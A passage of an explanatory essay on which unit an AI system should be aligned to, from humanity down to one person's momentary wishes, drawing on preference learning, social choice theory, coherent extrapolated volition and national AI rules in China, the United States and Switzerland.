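# Choosing the unit of alignment: humanity, nation, community, individual or moment

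## What is a unit of alignment, and what depends on the choice?

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems behave in line with human intentions, preferences or values. Much of the current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers use "alignment" in several senses, and *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) traces much of the confusion to disagreement about whether they are trying to align, for example, a model's performance on single tasks or the conduct of a general-purpose agent.

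The word "human" is just as vague. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) found that several well-known definitions depend on an unexplained "we" or "our". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, warns against machines whose objectives are "imperfectly aligned with our own". Here "our" could mean all of humanity or some representative group.

A unit of alignment is the group, person, or person at a given moment whose values or preferences count as the standard for a system's behaviour. Units range from humanity, the coarsest, to one person at one moment, the finest. The choice matters in practice because the same evidence about what people want can lead a developer to different system behaviour, depending on how the developer groups those people.

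### How preferences get into a system

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text and then adjust its behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic adjustment in three steps. First, developers train the model to follow requests. Second, they collect preference data, records of which of two or more answers people chose or rated higher, and use these to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Third, they tune the original model towards answers that score well. These steps are now part of a longer process that also includes training on tasks with checkable answers.

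A typical preference record contains a request, the answer someone preferred and the answer they rejected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such records as ground truth. People make these judgments under particular instructions, in a particular culture and often in a hurry, and two reasonable people may disagree.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of pairwise choice. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a judge picks A is

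$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 for answer A gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same number to both doesn't change it. The developer fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula has no term for who is choosing. Suppose half the judges always want A and the other half always want B. The best-fitting gap between A and B is zero, just as it would be if every judge were indifferent. Pooling, which means treating many people's data as if they came from one person, erases the difference between these two groups. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the result as something like a "hidden social welfare function", a rule for combining many people's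 interests into one ranking that nobody has openly adopted. Direct preference optimisation, which does not use a separate reward model, has the same problem because it does not specify whose preferences count either.

### The five units

- Humanity: the standard is the judgments of people everywhere, combined in some way.
- Nation: the standard is the judgments of the people of one country.
- Community: the standard is the judgments of a group with something in common besides citizenship, such as a faith, a language, a profession, a town or an online forum. A community may sit inside one country or cross borders.
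- Individual: the standard is one person's values and preferences as they hold over time.
- Moment: the standard is one person's momentary state, meaning what that person wants, feels and believes at the time of a request.

The distinction between the individual and the moment is the least familiar. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish a user's immediate desires from the final goals behind them and from the user's long-term wellbeing. A programmer who asks for help with one bug wants that bug fixed now, but also wants the whole program to work. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that a system fitted to someone's preferences at one moment may misrepresent that person's longer-term commitments.

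Choosing a unit does not settle what a system should do when people within that unit disagree. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat this as a separate choice with three main options. A system can present the range of views people hold, answer faithfully from one stated perspective, or reproduce each view as often as it occurs in the population.

### Four questions to keep apart

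A woman who looks after her ailing father might ask a chatbot whether she should go away for a month and leave him in a care home he dislikes. In this case, the question "Whose values should the chatbot follow?" can mean at least four things.

The unit of alignment is the person or group whose judgments are the standard for a good answer. Candidates range from humanity as a whole to one person's state of mind on a particular evening.

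It can also mean who gives the instructions, in this case the daughter and the companies behind the product. Askell and Carlsmith call those whose instructions Claude should give weight to "principals": Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar ranking, a "chain of command" that settles conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Such a ranking determines which instruction prevails, but it leaves a good deal open when the user gives no instruction and asks what she ought to do. Who gives the instructions and who should benefit can also differ by design. OpenAI writes that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously".

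Another question is whose welfare the answer affects. The father has a great deal at stake but takes no part in the conversation. Economists call this kind of effect an externality. When it comes from serving one person or group, it is a spillover on those outside. A developer could weigh the father's welfare heavily while consulting only the daughter's values, or could poll a whole country and still neglect his welfare.

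Last, someone has to choose the unit, and at present that is mostly the developer. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec, its public framework for model behaviour, and a group drawn from across the company approves them after taking in public feedback. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which analyses PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences about chatbots, says that laboratories exercise "private, unaccountable sovereignty" when they define appropriate behaviour for a global audience, and calls for regulation and public participation. This objection is about who decides, and does not show that any particular decision was wrong, since a company might choose a sensible unit without having the right to choose, and a citizens' assembly might choose a poor one.

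Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers on the social side of alignment and found that the papers often did not define the population concerned. They ask researchers to state what they are aligning, to what, for whom and at which level. The review covered only English-language papers from a single language technology archive, so other fields may do better.

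A system can use facts about a unit as information without giving that unit's judgments authority. To help the daughter, the chatbot needs to know what country she lives in, what respite care exists there, whether the law obliges children to support their parents, and what her relatives are likely to say. It would be giving the nation authority if it advised her to stay because most of her compatriots think a daughter should. *Justice After Identity* (2026) likewise treats preferences as evidence relevant to alignment but not as the final standard, because some procedure still has to evaluate them and settle conflicts between them.

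The distinction between information and authority also applies to the smallest unit, the moment. Her guilt tonight is useful information whichever unit we choose, but whether it should guide the advice is a question of authority. Separating the two resolves some apparent disputes about units, because a system can draw information from all five units and give authority to only one.

### Earlier ways of dividing the ground

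Hou and Green (2023), in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, set out four levels and examine how they affect one another: individual and familial, organisational, national, and global. In their main example, social media companies rank posts by engagement, American law requires them to remove relatively little, and the harm extends to attacks on minorities in Myanmar. Individuals push back through purchases and votes, and governments through regulation. Hou and Green conclude that all the levels must be consistent with one another, or a problem solved at one will reappear at the next. The framework is useful for tracing influence between levels, but it gives no guidance where two nations sincerely hold opposite views.

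Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A directly aligned system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever the effect on others, while a socially aligned system pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. They define the operator as whoever creates, runs and controls the system. In the daughter's case, that is closer to the company than to her, so direct alignment is not the same as alignment to an individual user. Social alignment combines two of the questions above, whose goals set the standard and whose welfare counts.

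They also describe group, country and world "spheres", and observe that agreement generally falls as groups grow. A large group's agreement forms a partial ordering, a ranking with gaps in it. At the world level they see many significant disagreements, but also near-universal agreement on some important matters, such as basic safety measures to avoid human extinction and human involvement in the gravest decisions of autonomous weapons.

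*Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the five units. Its "audience" dimension runs from dyadic (one person and one system) through small-group and public (a community) to mass (everyone). It has no separate category for the nation, although the paper's worked example contrasts mental health counselling in the United States and China. A second dimension, "transience", separates semantic alignment, which holds across times and contexts, from episodic alignment, which applies to a particular time, place or setting.

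Treating time as a separate dimension is useful because it shows that the moment differs from the other units in kind as well as size. It also shows that a large group can have episodic standards. Varshney and colleagues give the example of an organisation's rule that staff get a manager's approval before booking flights. They mostly leave open how to choose a scope, apart from advice to narrow it until few conflicts remain.

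### One hundred people, grouped five ways

An invented example shows how much the grouping matters. A hundred people are asked whether advice to a carer should put the carer's needs before those of an ailing parent. Fifty live in country A, where 19 of the 20 people in one community say yes, as do 16 of the 30 in the other. The other fifty live in country B, where 8 of the 40 people in one community say yes, as do 7 of the 10 in the other.

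In this example, a system gives each unit one answer, the one that suits the most people. The last column shows how often that answer suits a person on a given occasion if each person departs from their usual answer one time in five.

| Unit | Answers given | People whose usual answer it matches | Occasions in 100 on which it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity | either one, since the vote ties | 50 | 50 |
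| Nation | yes in A, no in B | 70 | 62 |
| Community | yes, yes, no, yes | 74 | about 64 |
| Individual | each person's usual answer | 100 | 80 |
| Moment | each person's answer on the day | does not apply | 100 |

The evidence is the same in every row. Someone in B's community of ten gets a yes if the unit is the community and a no if it is the nation. If the unit is humanity, the system could toss a coin, and in Korinek and Balwit's terms the question falls into a gap in the world's ranking.

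Moving from humanity to nations suits 20 more people, but moving from nations to communities adds only 4. Those 4 all come from the community of ten, where 7 people gain and 3 lose. Country A gains nothing from being split because both its communities have a majority for yes, even though one is 95% yes and the other 53%. With one answer per unit, a finer division helps only where a smaller unit's majority differs from that of the larger unit it belongs to.

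One occasion in five is high but realistic. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the cases across three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to the same case about 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the trade-offs were harder. Some seemed to be simplifying how they decided, while others varied in ways that looked random, which could reflect attention or the time of day. A system fitted to the moment follows both kinds of change equally, so its perfect score in the table comes partly from matching people's slips.

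The figures rise down the table for a general reason. When a developer splits a group in two, it can always give both halves the answer it gave the whole, so the best it can do after the split is at least as good as before. With $y_1$ and $y_2$ people saying yes in the two halves, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ saying no,

$$\max(y_1+y_2,\; n_1+n_2) \;\le\; \max(y_1,n_1)+\max(y_2,n_2)$$

A finer unit is certain to suit at least as many people as a coarser one only if two conditions hold. First, the finer units must fit inside the coarser ones. If the same hundred people are grouped instead into two faiths that straddle the border, each with 25 in favour and 25 against, one answer per faith suits only 50 people, fewer than one answer per nation. Second, the developer must know people's preferences. In practice it estimates them, and the estimates get worse as the groups get smaller.

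Within those conditions, fit to known preferences never falls as the unit shrinks, so a developer that chose its unit by fit alone would always choose the moment. Any case for a coarser unit has to rest on something the count leaves out. For example, the table records what a hundred people think about advice to carers, but not what happens to the parent being cared for.

Fit is also easy to misreport, because a model can fit a coarse unit well while fitting every group inside it badly. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size and a choice between two options. In the first group 80% of people prefer option A, and in the second 20% do. A model chooses A 20% of the time for the first group and 80% for the second. Over the whole population, people and model both choose A half the time, so the total variation distance between them (with two options, the difference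 in the share choosing A) is zero, even though it is 0.6 within each group.

The same can happen with the carer figures. A chatbot that said yes to 30% of people in country A and 70% in country B would match the hundred as a whole exactly, but would be out by 0.4 in both countries. Conversely, if the groups do not overlap and together include everyone, a model that matches each group, weighted by its size, must also match the total. Because a match to the total does not guarantee a match to each group, a developer that claims a fit to nations or communities has to measure it in each one.

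## Can an AI system be aligned to humanity as a whole?

Aligning an AI system to humanity could mean aligning it to the average of what people now prefer, to what humanity would want on reflection, or to principles that people with different values could all accept. Today's training methods come closest to the first, although they don't really compute an average.

### How pooled training settles disagreement

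When a developer pools many people's preference data, the reward model still gives each answer a single score, so training has to settle people's disagreements. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the standard method does this by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

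The proof is short. Suppose there are $m$ answers and the developer fits Bradley–Terry scores to comparisons that cover every pair equally often. At the best fit, every answer $a$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b\neq a} P(a \succ b) \;=\; \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

The left side is the answer's actual Borda count. The right side is the count the fitted scores predict, which is larger for answers with higher scores. Ranking the answers by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

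This can differ from majority rule. Suppose five people rank three pieces of advice for the daughter who is wondering whether to leave her father in a care home for a month.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | Go for a month | Go for a week | Stay |
| Two people | Go for a week | Stay | Go for a month |

A Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. The week wins with 7 points, against 6 for the month and 2 for staying, even though three of the five people put the month first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pattern of rankings, with colours instead of advice, to show that pooled training can overrule a majority. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these five people's choices gives the week a score about 0.3 higher than the month's. The reward model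 would then predict that 58% of people prefer the week to the month, when only 40% do.

Whether this is a fault depends on what people want from a shared system. The week is nobody's last choice, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. That sounds attractive for a system that serves the whole world, but critics have long complained that the rule rewards blandness, and giving everyone the same compromise might also make opinion more uniform.

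More awkwardly, the result depends on which options are listed. Without "stay", the month would have beaten the week by three to two. Adding "stay" reverses this without anyone changing their mind about the other two.

The result also depends on how the developer prepares the data. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects reduce each comparison to its majority verdict before training. This changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. Here the month wins both of its contests, so reducing the data this way changes the advice.

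The Borda result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models score every answer with one set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which such a model ranks answer A above answer B even though every annotator preferred B.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. To use invented figures, if 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 10, mentioning it brings an average gain of 1.2 units per user, even though most users would prefer that it didn't.

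Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that sees only pooled comparisons can always rank answers by average benefit, even with unlimited data. A ranking learned from such data does match the ranking by average benefit in some cases, for instance when people's departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every answer. But a developer with only ordinary pooled data cannot honestly claim to have found what people want on average. According to Halpern and colleagues, collecting two comparisons per person instead of one can be enough, under fairly mild assumptions, to work out what types of preference exist in a population and how common each is.

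### Arrow's theorem, and how much of it applies

A better voting rule would help only up to a point. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings can have every property one might reasonably ask of it. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give his conditions:

- The rule must work for any set of individual rankings.
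- It must produce a complete and consistent group ranking. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking must put A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B must depend only on how individuals rank A and B. This condition is known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

With three or more options, the only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to training from human feedback and concludes that any rule meeting these conditions must give all authority to a single evaluator.

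The theorem does help explain the carer example. A reward model gives each answer one number, so its ranking is always complete and consistent. Since no single person dictates the scores, one of the other conditions has to fail, and in the example that condition is independence.

But reward modelling differs from an election. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) points out that voting theory usually assumes a fixed list of candidates and voters who rank all of them. Annotators see only a small sample of the endless possible answers, and the developer needs scores for answers that nobody has judged. Some standard requirements, such as electing any candidate whom a majority ranks first, therefore have no clear equivalent. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls results like Arrow's "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for this reason.

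A chatbot also doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. Suppose three people's rankings form a cycle, so that a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and another prefers C to A. Any single winner would be arbitrary. Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities chosen so that no other set would beat it in a majority vote on average. In this cycle, each answer gets a probability of one third. In the carer example, the month would get 100%, because it beats each alternative head to head. They favour this rule because it is the only one that meets Arrow's main conditions once those are restated for probabilities. Its drawback is that two users with the same question may get different advice by chance.

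Arrow's theorem applies to a nation, a parish or three friends choosing a restaurant as much as to humanity, and the only exception is a unit of one person. It is therefore a reason for developers to say which rule they use to combine preferences, but not to choose a nation over humanity as the unit of alignment.

### What humanity would want on reflection

Some proposals try to remove the mistakes in people's present preferences before combining those preferences. The best known is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the goal for a future AI far more capable than people. CEV extends the idea of a reflective preference to the whole species. It is what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people we would like to be, and had matured further together.

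Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not his volition, since he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI would make the same kind of correction for everyone, on moral questions as well as factual ones, and act where the results agree.

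Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people share them. A strong and clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one among 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted preventing something to require less agreement than bringing it about, so that the system would be reluctant to steer people into a particular future but would respond readily to warnings. He almost immediately reclassified these rules about agreement as possible features of a good future rather than fixed parts of the starting design.

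He argues that everyone should be included because programmers do not deserve a bigger say than other people. He asks what advice one would give to terrorists who were building such a system and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. One would tell them to work out what they would think if they knew more, and to include the rest of the world, rather than trust their current values. The terrorists would give him the same advice, so he takes it himself.

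He rejects starting with a system fitted to each individual's volition separately. A collective process could later decide to let individuals go their own way, but a system that began with separate individuals could not revise the rules governing how they affect one another, so any mistake in those rules would last.

One objection is that people's reflective preferences may never converge. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, answers that the AI should not intervene where they don't. If nearly everyone wants to survive but people disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should protect their lives and not interfere with their choice of toppings. This is a sensible reply, but it means that CEV may give no guidance on many of the questions people ask a chatbot.

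A harder worry to answer is that most people might be selfish even after reflection and would, for example, approve of creating artificial people to enslave them. Arbital suggests letting the project's contributors accept or reject the result as a whole, with a fallback that leaves out anyone whose volition would ignore everybody else's. That might prevent a catastrophe, but it also gives the builders a veto, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

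Combining people's reflective preferences is a further problem. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's criticism of one bargaining scheme, in which a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if negotiations fail. If 1% of people sincerely wanted to make everyone else suffer, they could demand enormous concessions in return for not doing so. Using reflective preferences also leaves open whose preferences to include. A commenter on the Arbital page points out that "everyone" is not an obvious group, since some would count every living person equally, while others would include animals, the dead or future generations.

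Arbital calls CEV too difficult for anyone's first attempt at a very powerful AI. CEV also can't be used to test current systems, because nobody can compute what it would recommend and compare a chatbot's behavior with that.

### Principles that people could accept for different reasons

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) looks for principles that people could regard as fair while keeping their own values, rather than for the correct morality. Even if someone found the correct morality, reasonable people would still disagree about it, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on them. Gabriel describes three ways of finding fair principles.

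The first is an overlapping consensus, in which people endorse the same principles for different reasons. The term comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who applied it to a state whose citizens hold different faiths and philosophies. Gabriel's main candidate is human rights. A believer who thinks life is sacred and an atheist who thinks rights prevent suffering can both oppose torture. Support is widest for rights not to be harmed, which rule out some conduct but give little guidance on what else to do. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance, but fewer people agree on them. Human rights also mainly concern how states treat individuals, so someone has to work out what they require of a chatbot.

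Existing codes of AI ethics show only partial consensus. Gabriel cites a 2019 review of 84 such documents by Jobin and colleagues, who found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but serious disagreement about what these words meant. Companies had written the largest share of the codes, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little part in them.

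The second way is Rawls's veil of ignorance. People choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society, so they can't favour themselves. Gabriel thinks they would ask for safe systems, rule out actions that benefit nobody and, more tentatively, keep some human control. They might also insist that AI benefit the worst-off. In the carer example, people behind the veil would not know whether they were the daughter or the father, so they would have to take both seriously, which is an improvement on polling carers. But nobody can carry out the experiment, so its results are one thinker's estimate of what others would choose. Gabriel also expects that people would choose different principles for a personal assistant and for an AI system that runs public services.

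His third way is social choice, which combines people's views through a fair procedure. A system could combine preferences continuously, but it would then face the problems of Borda and Arrow. Or people could debate and vote on general principles and leave the details to the system. Gabriel thinks voting has an advantage over the other two ways, because people's actual endorsement gives a principle a legitimacy that a good argument alone does not. It remains open whether the voters should be individuals or states, and a vote on principles can also run into Arrow's theorem.

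These approaches all suggest that humanity can set a standard most easily for what an AI should not do. Human rights are most secure as prohibitions, CEV was designed to forbid more readily than to command, and Korinek and Balwit found near-universal agreement on avoiding human extinction. None of these approaches clearly settles whether the daughter should take her month away. Human rights might bar a chatbot from helping her abandon her father without food or care, but they would leave her to choose between a week and a month.

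### Who has actually been asked

Much of the published research has relied on people who were easy to hire. Conitzer and colleagues found that, up to 2024, researchers had recruited evaluators through the online freelance marketplaces Mechanical Turk and Upwork, outsourcing companies such as Scale AI and Lionbridge, or platforms built for a single project. These are reasonable places to find workers, but developers have no grounds for treating those workers as a sample of humanity.

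OpenAI made a more deliberate attempt to consult people in *Collective alignment* (2025). It recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries and originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, and others in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree about the right response. They ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their ranking, in their own language if they preferred. OpenAI had used a model to write three of the answers to cover a range of opinions, and took the fourth from GPT-4o.

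OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty about uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is encouraging, but it measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec and does not show whose opinions ChatGPT expresses in ordinary use. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the model's reading, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec. An average can also hide a poor fit to particular countries, as Wu and Bodhwani's two-group example illustrates.

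The way OpenAI recruited participants is a bigger problem than how many it recruited. A random sample of 1,000 people can estimate the share of the world's population that holds a view to within about 3 percentage points. OpenAI's sample was not random, and everyone in it had to read English, which most people in the world cannot do. A larger survey with the same requirement would have the same bias.

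OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, wrote amendments and kept those that brought the ranking closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher caught some things that the automated method missed, such as participants wanting the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred some and rejected others. It did not check with the participants that the final wording reflected what they meant.

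Part of OpenAI's reason for caution was that participants had judged one conversation at a time. Someone may reasonably want a chatbot to write them a persuasive political message without considering what happens when millions of people ask for one. OpenAI's reviewers did consider that, along with the risk of mass manipulation. This was probably right, but it shows that even a worldwide survey measures individual preferences, and that the company made the judgment about the world's shared interest.

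### The case for humanity, and the annotators behind it

The strongest case for aligning AI to humanity as a whole comes from matters that affect everyone. A pandemic or a war started with AI's help would spread beyond the community whose values the AI followed, and a stable climate benefits people whether or not they helped to protect it. A smaller group can also agree unanimously on something that harms outsiders. Suppose a town of 1,000 people can save £10 each by dumping waste in a river, at a cost of £10 each to 10,000 people downstream. An AI aligned to the town's preferences would help with the dumping, however accurately those preferences were measured.

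Gabriel gives related reasons for looking beyond a single society's principles. Some widely supported local practices are oppressive. Decent groups with different moral outlooks still come into conflict, and giving each group an AI system that reflects its own outlook would not prevent this. AI may also be as hard to divide along borders as the internet.

Enlarging the unit does not automatically protect outsiders, however. If only 100 people live downstream, a vote of everyone affected approves the dumping by ten to one. Protecting them requires a principle, such as a right not to be poisoned, and averaging present preferences does not supply one. Even a unit that includes all of humanity leaves out animals and people not yet born, among others. The argument therefore supports a short list of worldwide limits much better than one worldwide answer to every question.

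The main objection is that a system said to be aligned to "humanity" is in practice aligned to a few thousand annotators and a developer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that a model trained on an unrepresentative group of contractors does not follow "society's preferences". The developer chooses whom to ask, what to ask, how to combine the answers and which results to act on. Even coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) does not avoid this problem. Yudkowsky concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that the programmers' choice of method may have large effects.

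The objection is weaker for a few limits that almost everyone supports. If 95% of people oppose helping anyone to start a pandemic, most people in even a badly chosen sample will probably oppose it too. The objection is much stronger for political speech, sexual content or duties to parents, where a different sample or voting rule could reverse the answer. On those questions, a developer that says its system reflects humanity is mostly describing its own choices, and users are unlikely to notice, because they have no other group's answer to compare it with.

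## Should the unit be the nation?

Unlike humanity, a nation has institutions that can make decisions for it. A parliament can pass a law about chatbots, courts can interpret it, and voters can remove the people who passed it. Most people also accept, within limits, that the state they live in has the right to make them follow rules they dislike. No AI company has a comparable right, so a developer that follows national rules can at least partly answer the charge that nobody authorised it to set standards for everyone.

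But aligning a system to a nation could mean following the state's rules or matching the people's opinions. Hou and Green observe that a country's rules on online content typically express the cultural values of most of its citizens, which are often close to those of its leaders, "though not always". Rules and opinions can differ when a court protects an unpopular minority against the majority, or when a government bans opinions that most citizens hold. Opinion surveys can show what people think, but the people who answer them have not agreed to bind anyone.

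### Rules made by states

Article 4 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires services such as chatbots to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". The twelve official values, which include prosperity, harmony, equality and patriotism, are too broad to settle much by themselves. The article's list of prohibited content has more effect. It includes inciting people to overturn the socialist system, harming the nation's image and undermining national unity, as well as terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information.

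The rules cover training as well as output. Providers must give clear rules to the people who label training data and teach them to comply with the law. The state's standard can therefore shape preference data before a developer trains a reward model on it. A provider that finds illegal content must stop it, correct the model (for example, by further training) and report to the authorities. Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, whatever the user's citizenship, and exempt research that developers do not offer to the public.

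These rules took effect in August 2023 and remain part of China's framework, according to *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) by Xinhua, the state news agency. Xinhua reported in September 2026 that chatbot services including Doubao and Qwen had tightened their review of training and output content during a campaign in which regulators removed more than 5.6 million items. The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, so the figure is poor evidence of how chatbots handle politics.

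The United States government has instead used its position as a customer. President Trump's July executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing a model's standing instructions, specifications or test results. The order also states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

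An elected president set the standard for neutrality without first asking what most Americans wanted from a chatbot. Americans disagree about DEI, and a later president could revoke the order or name a different dogma. The standard therefore reflects the government of the day more than the nation.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, sets out the details. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and it lapses in December 2027 unless the office decides otherwise. Agencies must ask vendors for a usage policy, documentation of the model, guidance for users and a way to report violations. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as paired political prompts, and for details of any changes a developer made to comply with another government's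 rules. Hickok (2026) objected in *Lawfare* that this lets vendors evaluate themselves.

By October 2026 agencies were applying the order in different ways. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, issued a contract clause that mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments". Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers, but the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time. The Pentagon stayed closer to the original wording. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that its head of contracting policy called compliance mandatory and supplied template contract language in a memo of 20 October.

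### Standards drawn from a nation's traditions and people

Switzerland's Apertus is an open language model built by two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre. Its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), describes a Swiss AI Charter of 11 articles, which the developers wrote by drawing on constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and multilingualism. They used the charter only for training on controversial topics. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, rated possible answers on these topics from 1 to 9 for how well they followed the charter, and the developers trained Apertus towards the higher-rated answers. For everything else they used an existing reward model.

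The developers also asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article. Among those who passed an attention check, agreement averaged 97.3% excluding "neutral or unsure" answers and about 91% including them. The developers concluded that the charter captures shared Swiss values. The survey suggests that residents find the charter acceptable, but it had no comparison group from another country, and people almost anywhere would probably approve of accurate answers and preventing harm. Residents ranked the article on knowledge and reasoning as the most important, and placed the one on collective decision-making, arguably the most Swiss of the 11, among the least important.

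The choice of judge also matters because Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, interpreted the Swiss charter in each case. This did not necessarily distort the result, but people could approve the charter's text without approving Qwen's interpretations of it. ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) released a new version, Apertus 1.5, in July 2026 and described sovereign AI infrastructure as their long-term goal.

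Anthropic went further by consulting the public before there was a text to approve. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe recruiting about 1,000 American adults, chosen to reflect the population by age, gender, income and region, and asking them what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, kept statements with support across the two opinion groups Polis had identified, and reworded them as principles for training.

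About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and compared them. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions they tested, such as age, religion and disability, and did about as well as the other on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious subjects, it was more likely to recast a request in positive terms than to refuse it. The two models' political opinions were similar.

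This is good evidence that a public can write usable rules with no obvious loss in performance, but weaker evidence that the rules expressed a national outlook. The constitution left out statements that split the two opinion groups, including one that would have put the needs of marginalised communities first and one that would have put individual liberty above collective welfare. It therefore did not settle the questions on which Americans most needed a decision. The researchers also chose the threshold for agreement and the final wording, as OpenAI did in its worldwide consultation.

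### How much variation in values is national?

A national standard is more useful if people in the same country resemble one another and differ from people elsewhere. Statisticians measure this by splitting the total variation in a value into a part between countries and a part within them. Suppose everyone has a score for, say, how much tradition matters to them. Country $c$ has a share $w_c$ of the population, an average score $\mu_c$ and a variance $\sigma_c^2$, and the average over everyone is $\mu$. Then

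$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_c w_c(\mu_c-\mu)^2}_{\text{between countries}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_c w_c\,\sigma_c^2}_{\text{within countries}}$$

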